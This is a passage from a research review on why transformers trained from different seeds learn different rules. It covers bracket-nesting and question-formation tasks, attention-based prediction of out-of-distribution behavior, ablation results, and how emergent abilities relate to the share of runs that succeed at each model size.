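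The split also appeared when 90% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, and even at 100% some runs still learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the data may have lacked variety. Another reason is that only the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule. The questions still fit both rules, so nothing in the training data showed that the linear rule was wrong.

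These histograms show two groups even though Zhao and colleagues don't describe removing unstable runs. Longer training may have given more runs time to settle, but neither study tested this directly.

Accuracy can make a continuum look like two groups. Suppose each network favors one auxiliary over the other by the same amount in every sentence, and most seeds give a preference close to zero. A network that slightly favors the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that slightly favors the first scores 0%, although they are nearly alike. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the OOD questions, because loss changes smoothly as a preference gets stronger. The distribution of losses also had separate peaks. The split was statistically significant under a dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. Li and colleagues likewise found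 a linear and a hierarchical group in the output probabilities of 79 question-formation transformers.

Which rule a network appears to follow can depend on what researchers score. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer favored the linear rule on one accuracy measure and the hierarchical rule on another. The transformer's complete questions did not favor the hierarchical rule. Percentages from studies that score different parts of the answer therefore can't be compared directly.

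Depth changed the shape of the distribution as well as its average. With 90% of the copied statements favoring the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, while some fell to 0%. An average of 70% could thus come from runs that all apply the hierarchical rule inconsistently, or from a mix in which 70% of runs always apply it and 30% never do. In the second case, a user might get a network that is wrong on every sentence where the two rules give different answers.

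Zhao and colleagues infer that three layers are too few to learn either rule fully. The result fits this inference, but a low score after a fixed amount of training doesn't prove that a network could never learn the rule. The benefit of depth may also have a limit, because Zhao and colleagues tested only three to six layers, and Murty and colleagues had found that ten-layer networks rarely succeeded.

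### Frequencies and single runs

In these experiments, the training data and the depth affect how likely a network is to learn each rule, and the seed determines which rule it learns in a particular run.

An early OOD test may not show which rule a network will end up learning. In Qin and colleagues' runs on the original dataset, every network scored 0% at some stage, including those that later learned the hierarchical rule, so a test at that stage couldn't have distinguished them. The networks might already have differed internally, since Ahuja and colleagues found a set of heads that followed the hierarchical rule when the whole network scored only 5%. But they didn't test whether such a set appears earlier, or is stronger, in the seeds that eventually succeed.

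The frequencies of the two rules are partly predictable. More center-embedded statements generally make the hierarchical rule more common, and mixtures make disagreement between seeds more likely. But the frequencies can change so abruptly that extrapolating from one dataset to a slightly different one could be badly wrong. Replacing 1% of the copied statements can turn guessing into consistent use of the linear rule, and going from 1% to 10% center-embedded statements makes the hierarchical rule the usual result.

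Adding training questions that distinguish the rules had a more reliable effect. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions consistent only with the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 original examples. Their networks then reached perfect accuracy within a few thousand steps, without the earlier fluctuations. However, the test sentences were no longer OOD, because the networks had trained on others of the same kind.

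## Predicting a bracket classifier's rule from its attention

In the grammar experiments, researchers tested each network on OOD sentences to find out which rule it followed. Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule without such a test, by examining how their 270 bracket networks distributed attention over in-distribution strings. Some attention patterns were much more common in networks that checked nesting. But disabling some of these patterns made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so a pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out.

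### The networks and their rules

For a string of n brackets, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. The difference is the depth at position j:

d(j) = o(j) − c(j).

In these terms, the counting rule requires only that d(n) = 0, and the nesting rule also requires d(j) ≥ 0 at every position.

The training set had 200,000 different strings with even lengths from 2 to 40, half properly nested and half with unequal counts of opening and closing brackets. The OOD test had 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. A network that classifies by counting scores 0% on this test.

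Li and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five seeds for the starting weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% ID accuracy.

OOD accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, including only three that scored 100%. When Li and colleagues mapped the networks so that those with similar OOD answers were close together, they saw a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster. They take this as evidence that networks either follow a rule or don't, with no continuum.

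The evidence for such a sharp division is mixed. The mapping method, t-SNE, can make groups look more separate than they are, and the three-layer networks had widely spread scores. Only 53% of all the networks reached an OOD accuracy of at most 20% or at least 80% and then stayed there for nearly all of the remaining training.

### A heuristic that appears only on unfamiliar strings

The 18 networks in the third cluster gave nearly identical answers. They labeled an OOD string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one. Their accuracy was about 55% because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket. They couldn't have relied on this heuristic alone for ID strings, because half the strings with unequal counts also begin with an opening bracket, and ID accuracy would have been only about 75%.

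All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with those settings. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, one that formed early in training and that the network later learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. Weight decay should remove such a circuit because the circuit no longer helps reduce the loss. Consistent with this hypothesis, all 60 one-layer networks with weight decay ended up counting.

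Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had also gone through a period with about 55% OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues could check individual answers only at five saved checkpoints, but at those checkpoints, one-layer networks with this accuracy almost always classified sequences by their first bracket. *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient on how to interpret trained networks, had already suggested that networks might have vestigial features, because they are much simpler early in training than later.

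This evidence is indirect because it comes from the networks' answers, not from an identified circuit. The networks could also have followed a single rule on all strings, answering True if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule scores 100% on ID data because every True training string meets both conditions and every False one has unequal counts. On the OOD strings the counts are always equal, so the answer depends only on the first bracket. A network that follows this rule doesn't need to suppress anything on familiar strings, where checking the first bracket is redundant. The check could still be left over from early training, and weight decay would tend to remove it for the same reason.

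### Which rule is simpler

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks usually came close to it, and only 2% scored below 20% on the OOD test. The 90 three-layer networks varied the most, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. The tendency to learn the nesting rule therefore rose and then fell with depth, as Murty and colleagues had found for grammar. The number of heads per layer had no significant effect.

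Weight decay made counting more common among one-layer and three-layer networks, but nesting more common among two-layer ones. Researchers often describe weight decay as a pressure toward simple rules. If the same rule were simpler for every network, weight decay should favor it at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the architecture.

It also seems to depend on the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measured the simplicity of a trained network by its local learning coefficient, λ. This coefficient describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the network's own. As ε approaches zero, halving it divides the region's volume by 2^λ, so when λ is low, many nearby settings work almost as well. In the Bayesian theory behind this measure, when two solutions fit a large dataset equally well,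 the one with lower λ is more probable. The idea that gradient descent also tends to find solutions with lower λ is a hypothesis.

Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other. For nesting networks, these included properly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Both rules label these strings False, so they don't show which rule is right.

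The researchers then trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on each of two altered datasets. On the original data, most networks counted and some checked nesting, and average OOD accuracy was 31%. With more strings like "(())))", all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. The other altered dataset had more strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a depth that was mostly below zero. It raised the average to 50%. Wang and Murfet had intended to raise accuracy by choosing strings that would increase λ for counting networks, but the strings decreased λ for those networks and decreased it much more for nesting networks.

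Li and colleagues could make either rule more common, but they couldn't tell from this which rule a particular seed would produce. To find out, they looked inside the trained networks.

### Attention heads that track violations

An attention head gives each position in a string a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that position. These networks produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined each head's weights at that marker.

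A position violates the nesting rule if its depth is negative. A head tracks violations in a string if its weights on the violating positions are all larger or all smaller than its weights on the other positions. For example, the string "())(((" has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and could occur in the training data. The weights below are invented to show two types of head, and the remaining weight goes to the markers at the start and end of the string.

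| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Violation-detecting head | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sign-matching head | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A violation-detecting head gives the larger weights to violating positions, and the only one in this example is position 3. A sign-matching head does the same if the final depth is negative, but otherwise gives the larger weights to the other positions. The final depth here is 2, so a sign-matching head would give position 3 the smallest weight. In "())())", the final depth is −2, so both types of head would give the larger weights to positions 3, 5 and 6.

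Heads don't always follow these patterns, so Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violating and non-violating positions. They use the same cutoff for the two types, sign-matching and violation-detecting. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

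No hierarchical head appeared in the first layer of any network. A likely reason is that a first-layer head receives only each bracket and its position in the string, so an earlier layer has to compute the depth.

The ID strings used to identify these heads are all False, since a properly nested string has no violations to track. A network could reject every one of them by counting. A head that tracks violations is therefore responding to something the network doesn't need to detect to do well in training, so it might reveal the network's rule.

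### How well the heads predicted the rule

Li and colleagues predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head on ID data would score above 50% on the OOD test. Among the 180 two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head did. But only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one, so the absence of a hierarchical head was much weaker evidence about a network's score than its presence.

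Networks can check nesting without a recognizable head because attention doesn't have to single out the violations. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the related task of predicting the next bracket in strings with several bracket types. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve it even if the second layer spreads its attention evenly, as long as the first layer supplies the type and depth of each bracket. In their experiments, networks that did well usually lacked the tidy attention patterns described in earlier work.

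A network with uniform attention could also check nesting. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and a closing one as −1, the average over the first j brackets is d(j)/j, where d(j) is the depth after bracket j. This average is negative exactly when the depth is negative. The first layer can compute it and mark the violating positions, and the second layer can average the marks, which gives a nonzero result if there is any violation. Neither layer needs a head that attends more to violations.

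Some of the heads' predictive success could reflect the networks' hyperparameters, settings such as depth and weight decay that researchers choose before training. Li and colleagues therefore tested three ways of predicting whether an unseen network belonged to the nesting cluster. They measured each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

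| Information used | AUROC, random held-out networks | AUROC, unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, they fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. Hyperparameters predicted a network's rule best, and did better than knowing only whether it had a hierarchical head. These tests included the one-layer networks, which never learn the nesting rule and are easy to classify.

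For the second column, they held out all 30 networks with a given depth and weight decay. The only hyperparameter that varied among those 30 was the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule, so predictions from hyperparameters were bound to be close to chance. The 0.73 shows that the heads carry some information about differences between networks trained in nearly the same way, though far from enough to identify every network's rule.

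Li and colleagues also compared networks with and without hierarchical heads at each combination of depth and weight decay. At every setting where some multilayer networks scored above 50% and others below, the median OOD accuracy of networks without a hierarchical head was at or below the 25th percentile of networks with one. At some settings the two distributions barely overlapped.

The general attention statistics, such as the largest weight in a string and the average position of the attention, were unrelated to nesting but predicted the rule about as well as the hierarchical heads did. Predicting the rule well therefore doesn't require noticing that heads track violations. The advantage of the heads is that researchers could base a prediction on them before comparing them with OOD behavior, whereas the statistical predictor first needed many networks whose OOD behavior was known.

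### The same test on questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on their 79 question-formation transformers, which all had six layers and differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for heads in the first three layers that focused on the main auxiliary just before the network began the question. A head qualified if it put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID examples.

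Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and 76% of them favored the hierarchical rule on OOD sentences. Of the networks that favored this rule, 85% had the head. These percentages imply that 53 of the 79 networks favored the hierarchical rule, including 45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting a network's rule from whether it has the head is therefore right for 57 networks, or 72%, a small improvement over the 67% from always predicting the hierarchical rule. The head had an AUROC of 0.76 for ranking unseen networks.

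In the ID questions, the first auxiliary is always the main auxiliary, so a head that picked out the first auxiliary would also qualify, even though it would fit the linear rule better. But in the bracket task, the ID strings at least show whether a head's weights follow the depth.

### Disabling the attention patterns

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks relied on these patterns by using ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. They made every head in a network give equal weight to all earlier positions. ID accuracy fell by only 0.5% on average, but OOD accuracy often changed substantially.

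The direction of the change depended on how the heads behaved on OOD strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as expected if those heads helped apply it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. The presence of either type predicted the nesting rule about equally well, even though the sign-matching heads were interfering with it. Replacing each head's weights with its average pattern gave similar results, and disabling one head at a time gave similar but weaker ones.

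This result applies less clearly to the heads used for the predictions, which Li and colleagues had identified on ID strings. When they classified heads by their ID behavior, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. This may be partly because heads can change roles. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings became violation-detecting on OOD strings.

It isn't known why a network that checks nesting would develop heads that interfere with the check. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads either arise as a side effect of learning the rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because networks trained with weight decay had them more often.

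In the question-formation networks, disabling the predictive heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy at 100%, so these heads neither clearly helped nor hindered the hierarchical rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the interference in the bracket networks as proof that such interference can happen, not as a general finding.

### Whether prediction requires a mechanism

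*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, challenged the view that only interventions can explain a network's behavior. In the full paper, Li and colleagues defend the instrumentalist position that a scientific concept must predict observations but doesn't have to describe something real. They claim that attention patterns reveal a network's general rule, without claiming that the patterns implement it.

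Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which learn from differences between populations without editing any genes. Editing a gene can disrupt unrelated processes, and ablation can mislead in a similar way. The effects of ablation on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

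*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers need different evidence for different claims. Observations can show that an internal pattern and a behavior occur together, but a third factor might be causing both, so showing that one affects the other takes an intervention.

In the bracket networks, the third factor could be the computation of depth. An early layer might compute the depth at each position, which the sign-matching heads would use to set their weights and other components would use to apply the nesting rule. The rule could then be predicted from the heads even though they don't implement it. Li and colleagues could accept this explanation, since they regard the heads only as a trace of the rule.

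Joshi and colleagues consider it harder to know when such a prediction will fail. They argue that success on one set of cases supports predictions about others only if it rules out internal explanations that would fit the first set and fail on the rest. For example, networks trained on different data might compute depth and develop the same heads but still decide by counting. The present correlation can't be used to foresee this. It supports predictions about networks from much the same training procedure, and it is better evidence of their strategy than of their mechanism.

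Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) also found experimental evidence that causal information improves predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer individual prompts correctly. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell within a given range. To find the activations that carried the comparison between the price and the limits, the researchers transplanted activations from one prompt into another and checked that the answer changed accordingly. To assess the answer to a new prompt, they transplanted those activations from it into several familiar prompts and checked whether the model still gave the answer the activations implied.

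When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, this method had an AUROC of 0.86. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.63, as did a simple classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt, which had reached 0.96 on familiar prompts. Transplanting activations gave the best predictions on eight of the ten OOD tests. Some activations strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, so a causal role isn't enough to make a good predictor. These experiments don't refute the bracket results, because they compared answers from one network rather than rules across many networks.

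Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did compare networks. They extracted a circuit for each class of image in 48 classifiers. They scored each classifier by the similarity between its circuits for the same class across image styles, minus the similarity between its circuits for different classes. On one set of images, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based only on activations. But the classifiers differed in architecture, training objective and regularization (methods such as weight decay). As with the bracket networks, some of the predictive power may come from these choices, so the result doesn't show that circuits can distinguish networks that differ only in seed.

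Simpler sources of information can also predict a model's behavior as well as internal measurements do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that overlap between circuits predicted which arithmetic problems language models would get right, but the models' uncertainty about their output predicted this at least as well. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a language model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behavior. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

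## Model size and the probability of learning to generalize

Depth and weight decay predicted which rule a bracket network learned better than its attention heads did, so choices made before training can change how likely a network is to learn a given rule. *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured how the probability of success changes with network size. The study later became *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which includes the eighty-run grammar experiment.

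Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain why large language models improve suddenly on some tests as developers make them larger. A model's average loss falls smoothly with size, but on these tests models score near zero up to a certain size and then do well. Researchers call these abilities emergent. Some think larger models acquire something new at that point, while skeptics blame scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that most curves showing these jumps rest on a single run at each size. If some runs of the same size fail and others succeed, a curve can jump just because one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

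### Adding and counting beyond the training length

The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks. In the addition task, every digit has a label, and the network writes the answer starting from the units digit. For 34 + 28 it writes 2 and then 6, so it can carry as it goes. The labels show which digits to add together. In each problem, the labels start at a random point in a range long enough for the test problems, so the network sees every label in training even though it never sees a sum that long. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. In the counting task, a network given 5 and 9 must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. In both tasks, an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

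Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They varied the number of layers (depth) and the number of attention heads per layer (width) separately, each from 1 to 12. At many sizes, the addition networks split into two groups, one with very low accuracy and one with very high accuracy.

Suppose a failed run scores 0%, a successful run scores 80%, and model size affects only the share of runs that succeed. Two researchers each plot a curve of score against size, training one network per size.

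| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy | First researcher's runs | Second researcher's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The mean never rises by more than 16 points from one size to the next, but the most common result jumps by 80 points. The first researcher would report that the ability emerges at size 4. With these probabilities, about 56% of researchers would see a single jump, though not all at the same size, and about 43% would see a model succeed at one size and another fail at a larger size.

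The real addition results had the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the test problems right. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from one step discussed below. The average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

Two scores from earlier work on emergence were used to find the most and least abrupt curves. For a rising curve, both scores divide the total rise by a typical step between neighboring sizes. The "linearity" score uses the root mean square of the steps, and the "breakthroughness" score uses the square root of the median squared step, which one unusually large jump barely affects. A curve that goes 2%, 3%, 5%, 95%, 97% has a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 47.5. One that goes 2%, 26%, 50%, 74%, 97% scores about 4 on both. Of all 250 seeds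 in the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear.

Neither seed has a tendency to jump or to improve smoothly. Networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so seed 93's starting weights at one size are not meaningfully related to its starting weights at the next. Its curve is therefore a series of unrelated draws, like each researcher's column in the table. A curve is smooth when all its draws come from the same group and that group's accuracy improves with size.

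### The smallest networks that succeed

In the addition task, the second group, made up of successful runs, appeared suddenly when networks reached three layers or two heads per layer. Smaller networks all failed. Some runs did very well as soon as any succeeded, and the failures didn't gradually spread toward higher scores before a separate group formed.

Zhao and colleagues measured these changes with the Wasserstein distance between the scores at each size and the scores at the largest size. For two sets of N runs, sort each set from lowest to highest, so that aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th scores. The distance is

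W₂ = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²].

With width held fixed, this distance dropped most sharply when the successful group first appeared, and was changing only gradually by the time success became more common than failure. Zhao and colleagues call the first of these points the minimum capacity for the task, and they emphasize in the ICML 2026 version of their paper that it comes well before most seeds succeed. Someone who trained only one run per size would therefore probably overestimate the smallest size that can do the task. In the invented table, success is possible from size 2, but most runs fail until size 4.

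This explanation doesn't account for all of the abruptness. The share of successful addition runs jumped between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as an exception to the gradual trend. The exact threshold is also slightly uncertain, because an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split.

An experiment of this kind also can't easily distinguish an impossible result from a rare one. One-layer counting networks of every width were nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths they were trained on, but all of them failed on the longer sequences. With zero successes in 250 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The one-layer networks might also have needed more training, like the three-layer grammar networks.

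### When wider networks do worse

In the counting task, making networks wider at a fixed depth first lowered their mean accuracy and then raised it. If p is the share of successful runs, a their average accuracy and b the average accuracy of the failures, the mean is

pa + (1 − p)b.

The mean can therefore fall while the successful runs improve. For example, if failed runs score 0%, the share of successful runs falls from 80% to 50%, and their average accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, then the mean falls from 56% to 45%. Zhao and colleagues found that the successful runs, which they defined here as those above 50% accuracy, kept improving as width increased. The mean dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

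Part of that improvement could be a selection effect. Suppose half the successful runs score 60% and half score 90%, for an average of 75%. If the weaker half fall below the cutoff at the next model size, the average of the rest is 90%, even though no network has improved. So when the share of successful runs is falling, a rising average among them is weaker evidence of improvement.

The dip also complicates a conclusion from *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024). They reported that depth affects how likely a run is to succeed, while width affects how well the successful runs do. In the counting task, width clearly affected both. Zhao and colleagues suggested that competing solutions can cause such dips, but they didn't identify the solutions. Large language models show a similar pattern on some tests. The Inverse Scaling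 Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse, and on most of the winning tasks, even larger models later did better.

### Testing whether the two groups are real

The skeptics' objection to emergence also applies to the two groups of runs, because an exact-match score can make similar networks look very different. If a network gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a 40-digit answer completely right with probability q⁴⁰. This is 1% when q is 0.90, 13% when q is 0.95 and 67% when q is 0.99.

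Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with a score that changes smoothly. For a network f and a test set X, it is

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(f(x₀…xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ),

where x is a test sequence, xᵢ is its i-th token (here, a symbol such as a digit or label) and L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The score takes the worst token in each sequence and averages these losses over the test set. They didn't average over all tokens because that would hide rare mistakes. If a network gives a probability of 0.999 to 39 correct tokens and 0.01 to the fortieth, the average loss is only 0.12, but the maximum is 4.6.

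For addition, the model sizes whose runs split into two groups by accuracy also had two groups on this score. The evidence was less clear for counting, where the failed runs were more spread out. In the most divided setting, about 25% of runs failed, and their losses formed a wide bump instead of a sharp peak.

Hartigan's dip test, which they also used on the grammar results, gives a more formal check. If F(x) is the share of runs that score at most x, and G can be any single-peaked distribution, the test computes

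D = min over G of maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

The value of D is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the runs have one score and half have another. The test's p-value is the probability that a sample of the same size from a distribution without separate peaks would have a D at least as large. Zhao and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the losses in the multiple-choice experiment described below. For addition, the evidence for separate peaks is the shape of the plotted distributions. A significant result indicates more than one peak, but it doesn't show that the groups of runs follow different strategies.

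The distribution of training loss across runs had a single peak, so the successful and failed runs didn't form separate groups on the training data. Their losses might still differ slightly, because the failures could be concentrated at one end of the peak.

### Addition with a hundred digits

In an earlier study, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million weights to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. In ten runs with different starting weights and the same data order, all the networks were perfect on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The best run got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right. However, even if each run had only a 20% chance of success, the best of ten would still succeed 89% of the time.

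Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Accuracy varied with the data order even when the starting weights were the same, but some starting weights, which they compare to lucky lottery tickets, gave good results under nearly every order. In the lookup-table experiments of Liška and colleagues, by contrast, the starting weights of a good run were no more likely to succeed when reused than those of a bad run. Zhou and colleagues tested too few sets of starting weights to show how common the lucky ones are.

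Zhou and colleagues' results on size seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. Increasing the networks from 25 million to 268 million weights did not noticeably reduce the variation between runs, and one network with only 5 million weights reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than the largest. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Zhou and colleagues encoded digit positions differently and tested numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, while Zhao and colleagues tested numbers only 14% longer. Zhou and colleagues also usually trained five or ten runs per setting, too few to measure a moderate change in the probability of success.

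Some of the spread at 100 digits probably comes from exact-match scoring. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time would get 37% of 100-digit answers completely right, and a network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time would get 90%. Such networks could be using the same method with different reliability, whereas the two runs near zero look like they failed in a different way.

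Later results on length generalization are mixed. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained networks on sums with up to 16 digits alongside related tasks with up to 32, such as addition without carrying. The ability to handle longer numbers carried over to ordinary addition in only some of the five runs per setting, and accuracy on the longer sums fluctuated during training. The paper attributes the variation entirely to the starting weights because every run used the same dataset, but this follows only if every run also used the same example order.

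In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), the networks trained from all three seeds did well on problems that needed more reasoning steps than those in training. These networks apply the same layers repeatedly, which might make generalization more reliable. But with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to 71%.

### Multiple-choice questions

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same split in larger models, using two sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Because training these models from scratch many times would have cost too much, they instead gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further. They did this 20 times for each mixture of training data.

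The training data mixed news text with practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Guessing among its four options gives 25%. When practice questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%. When practice questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run beat guessing. Adding more of the relevant data therefore had much the same effect as increasing model size had in the addition task.

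With 10% practice questions, every run of the larger model did better than guessing, so there was no separate group of failing runs when measured by accuracy. Their losses still fell into several clusters, which means that accuracy hid differences between runs here rather than exaggerating them.

The models differed in training length as well as size, with the smaller model making two passes through the data and the larger one five. Zhao and colleagues chose these numbers so that performance on practice questions would level off, but some of the larger model's advantage could still come from longer training.

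A score near 0% is also much worse than guessing, and means that a model usually didn't answer with one of the permitted letters. The split between runs therefore largely reflects whether they learned the answer format. The better runs show that a model can combine the format with knowledge it already had, but even they didn't match the original 0.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.5% before the researchers replaced its last layers. The failed runs are evidence that training can have two typical outcomes, but they don't show that equally accurate networks perform differently on unfamiliar inputs, because the task they failed was part of their training data.

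Replacing the last layers is a limited substitute for new pretraining, because every run keeps the same earlier layers. The BERT experiments suggest that this shared pretraining matters, since models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more on HANS than models with the same pretraining. Zhao and colleagues asked for tests on models trained from scratch.

### Success as a matter of time

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, ran such a test on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The test used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model receives a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and must supply that number.

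Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, which supports the finding that larger models succeed more often. But ten successes in ten runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31%, and Baherwani and colleagues counted successes on a single prompt. When they tried several prompts of this kind on the largest model, only seven of the ten seeds solved all of them.

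Models of the same size trained from different seeds also learned the task at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability a model assigned to the correct number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps later. A failed run might therefore have succeeded with more training.

If so, the probability of success depends on training time as well as size. Suppose a run has the same small chance of learning the task at every step, and the average wait is τ steps. The share of runs that have learned it after t steps is then

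1 − e^(−t/τ).

Pythia's training lasted 143,000 steps. If the average wait were 200,000 steps, 51% of runs would succeed in that time. The share would be 76% with an average wait of 100,000 steps and 94% with 50,000. Whenever training stopped, some runs would have succeeded and the rest would not, and the share of successes would rise gradually as larger models learned faster. Real training is more complicated, partly because the step size usually shrinks over time, which may leave late runs stuck. Training the failed addition networks for longer would help show whether they were just slow.

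Baherwani and colleagues argue that the delay before a model learns a task is mostly the time its attention heads take to start attending to the right inputs. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers to compute each of 16 output bits from three of 16 input bits. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers pushed the heads toward the correct inputs.

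They suggest that larger models learn sooner because each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 5% and independent of the other heads, a model with four heads would succeed 19% of the time and one with twelve heads 46%. This would explain a gradual rise in success with size, but not the counting results of Zhao and colleagues, in which widening networks by adding heads made success less likely over part of the range. Adding layers also made networks worse at the 16-bit task, so not every way of adding capacity helps.

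The evidence from Pythia is limited to simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a consistent order across families of language models, so a seed could delay a skill by thousands of steps without changing which skills come before it.

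## Which induction circuit wins, as a function of the starting weights

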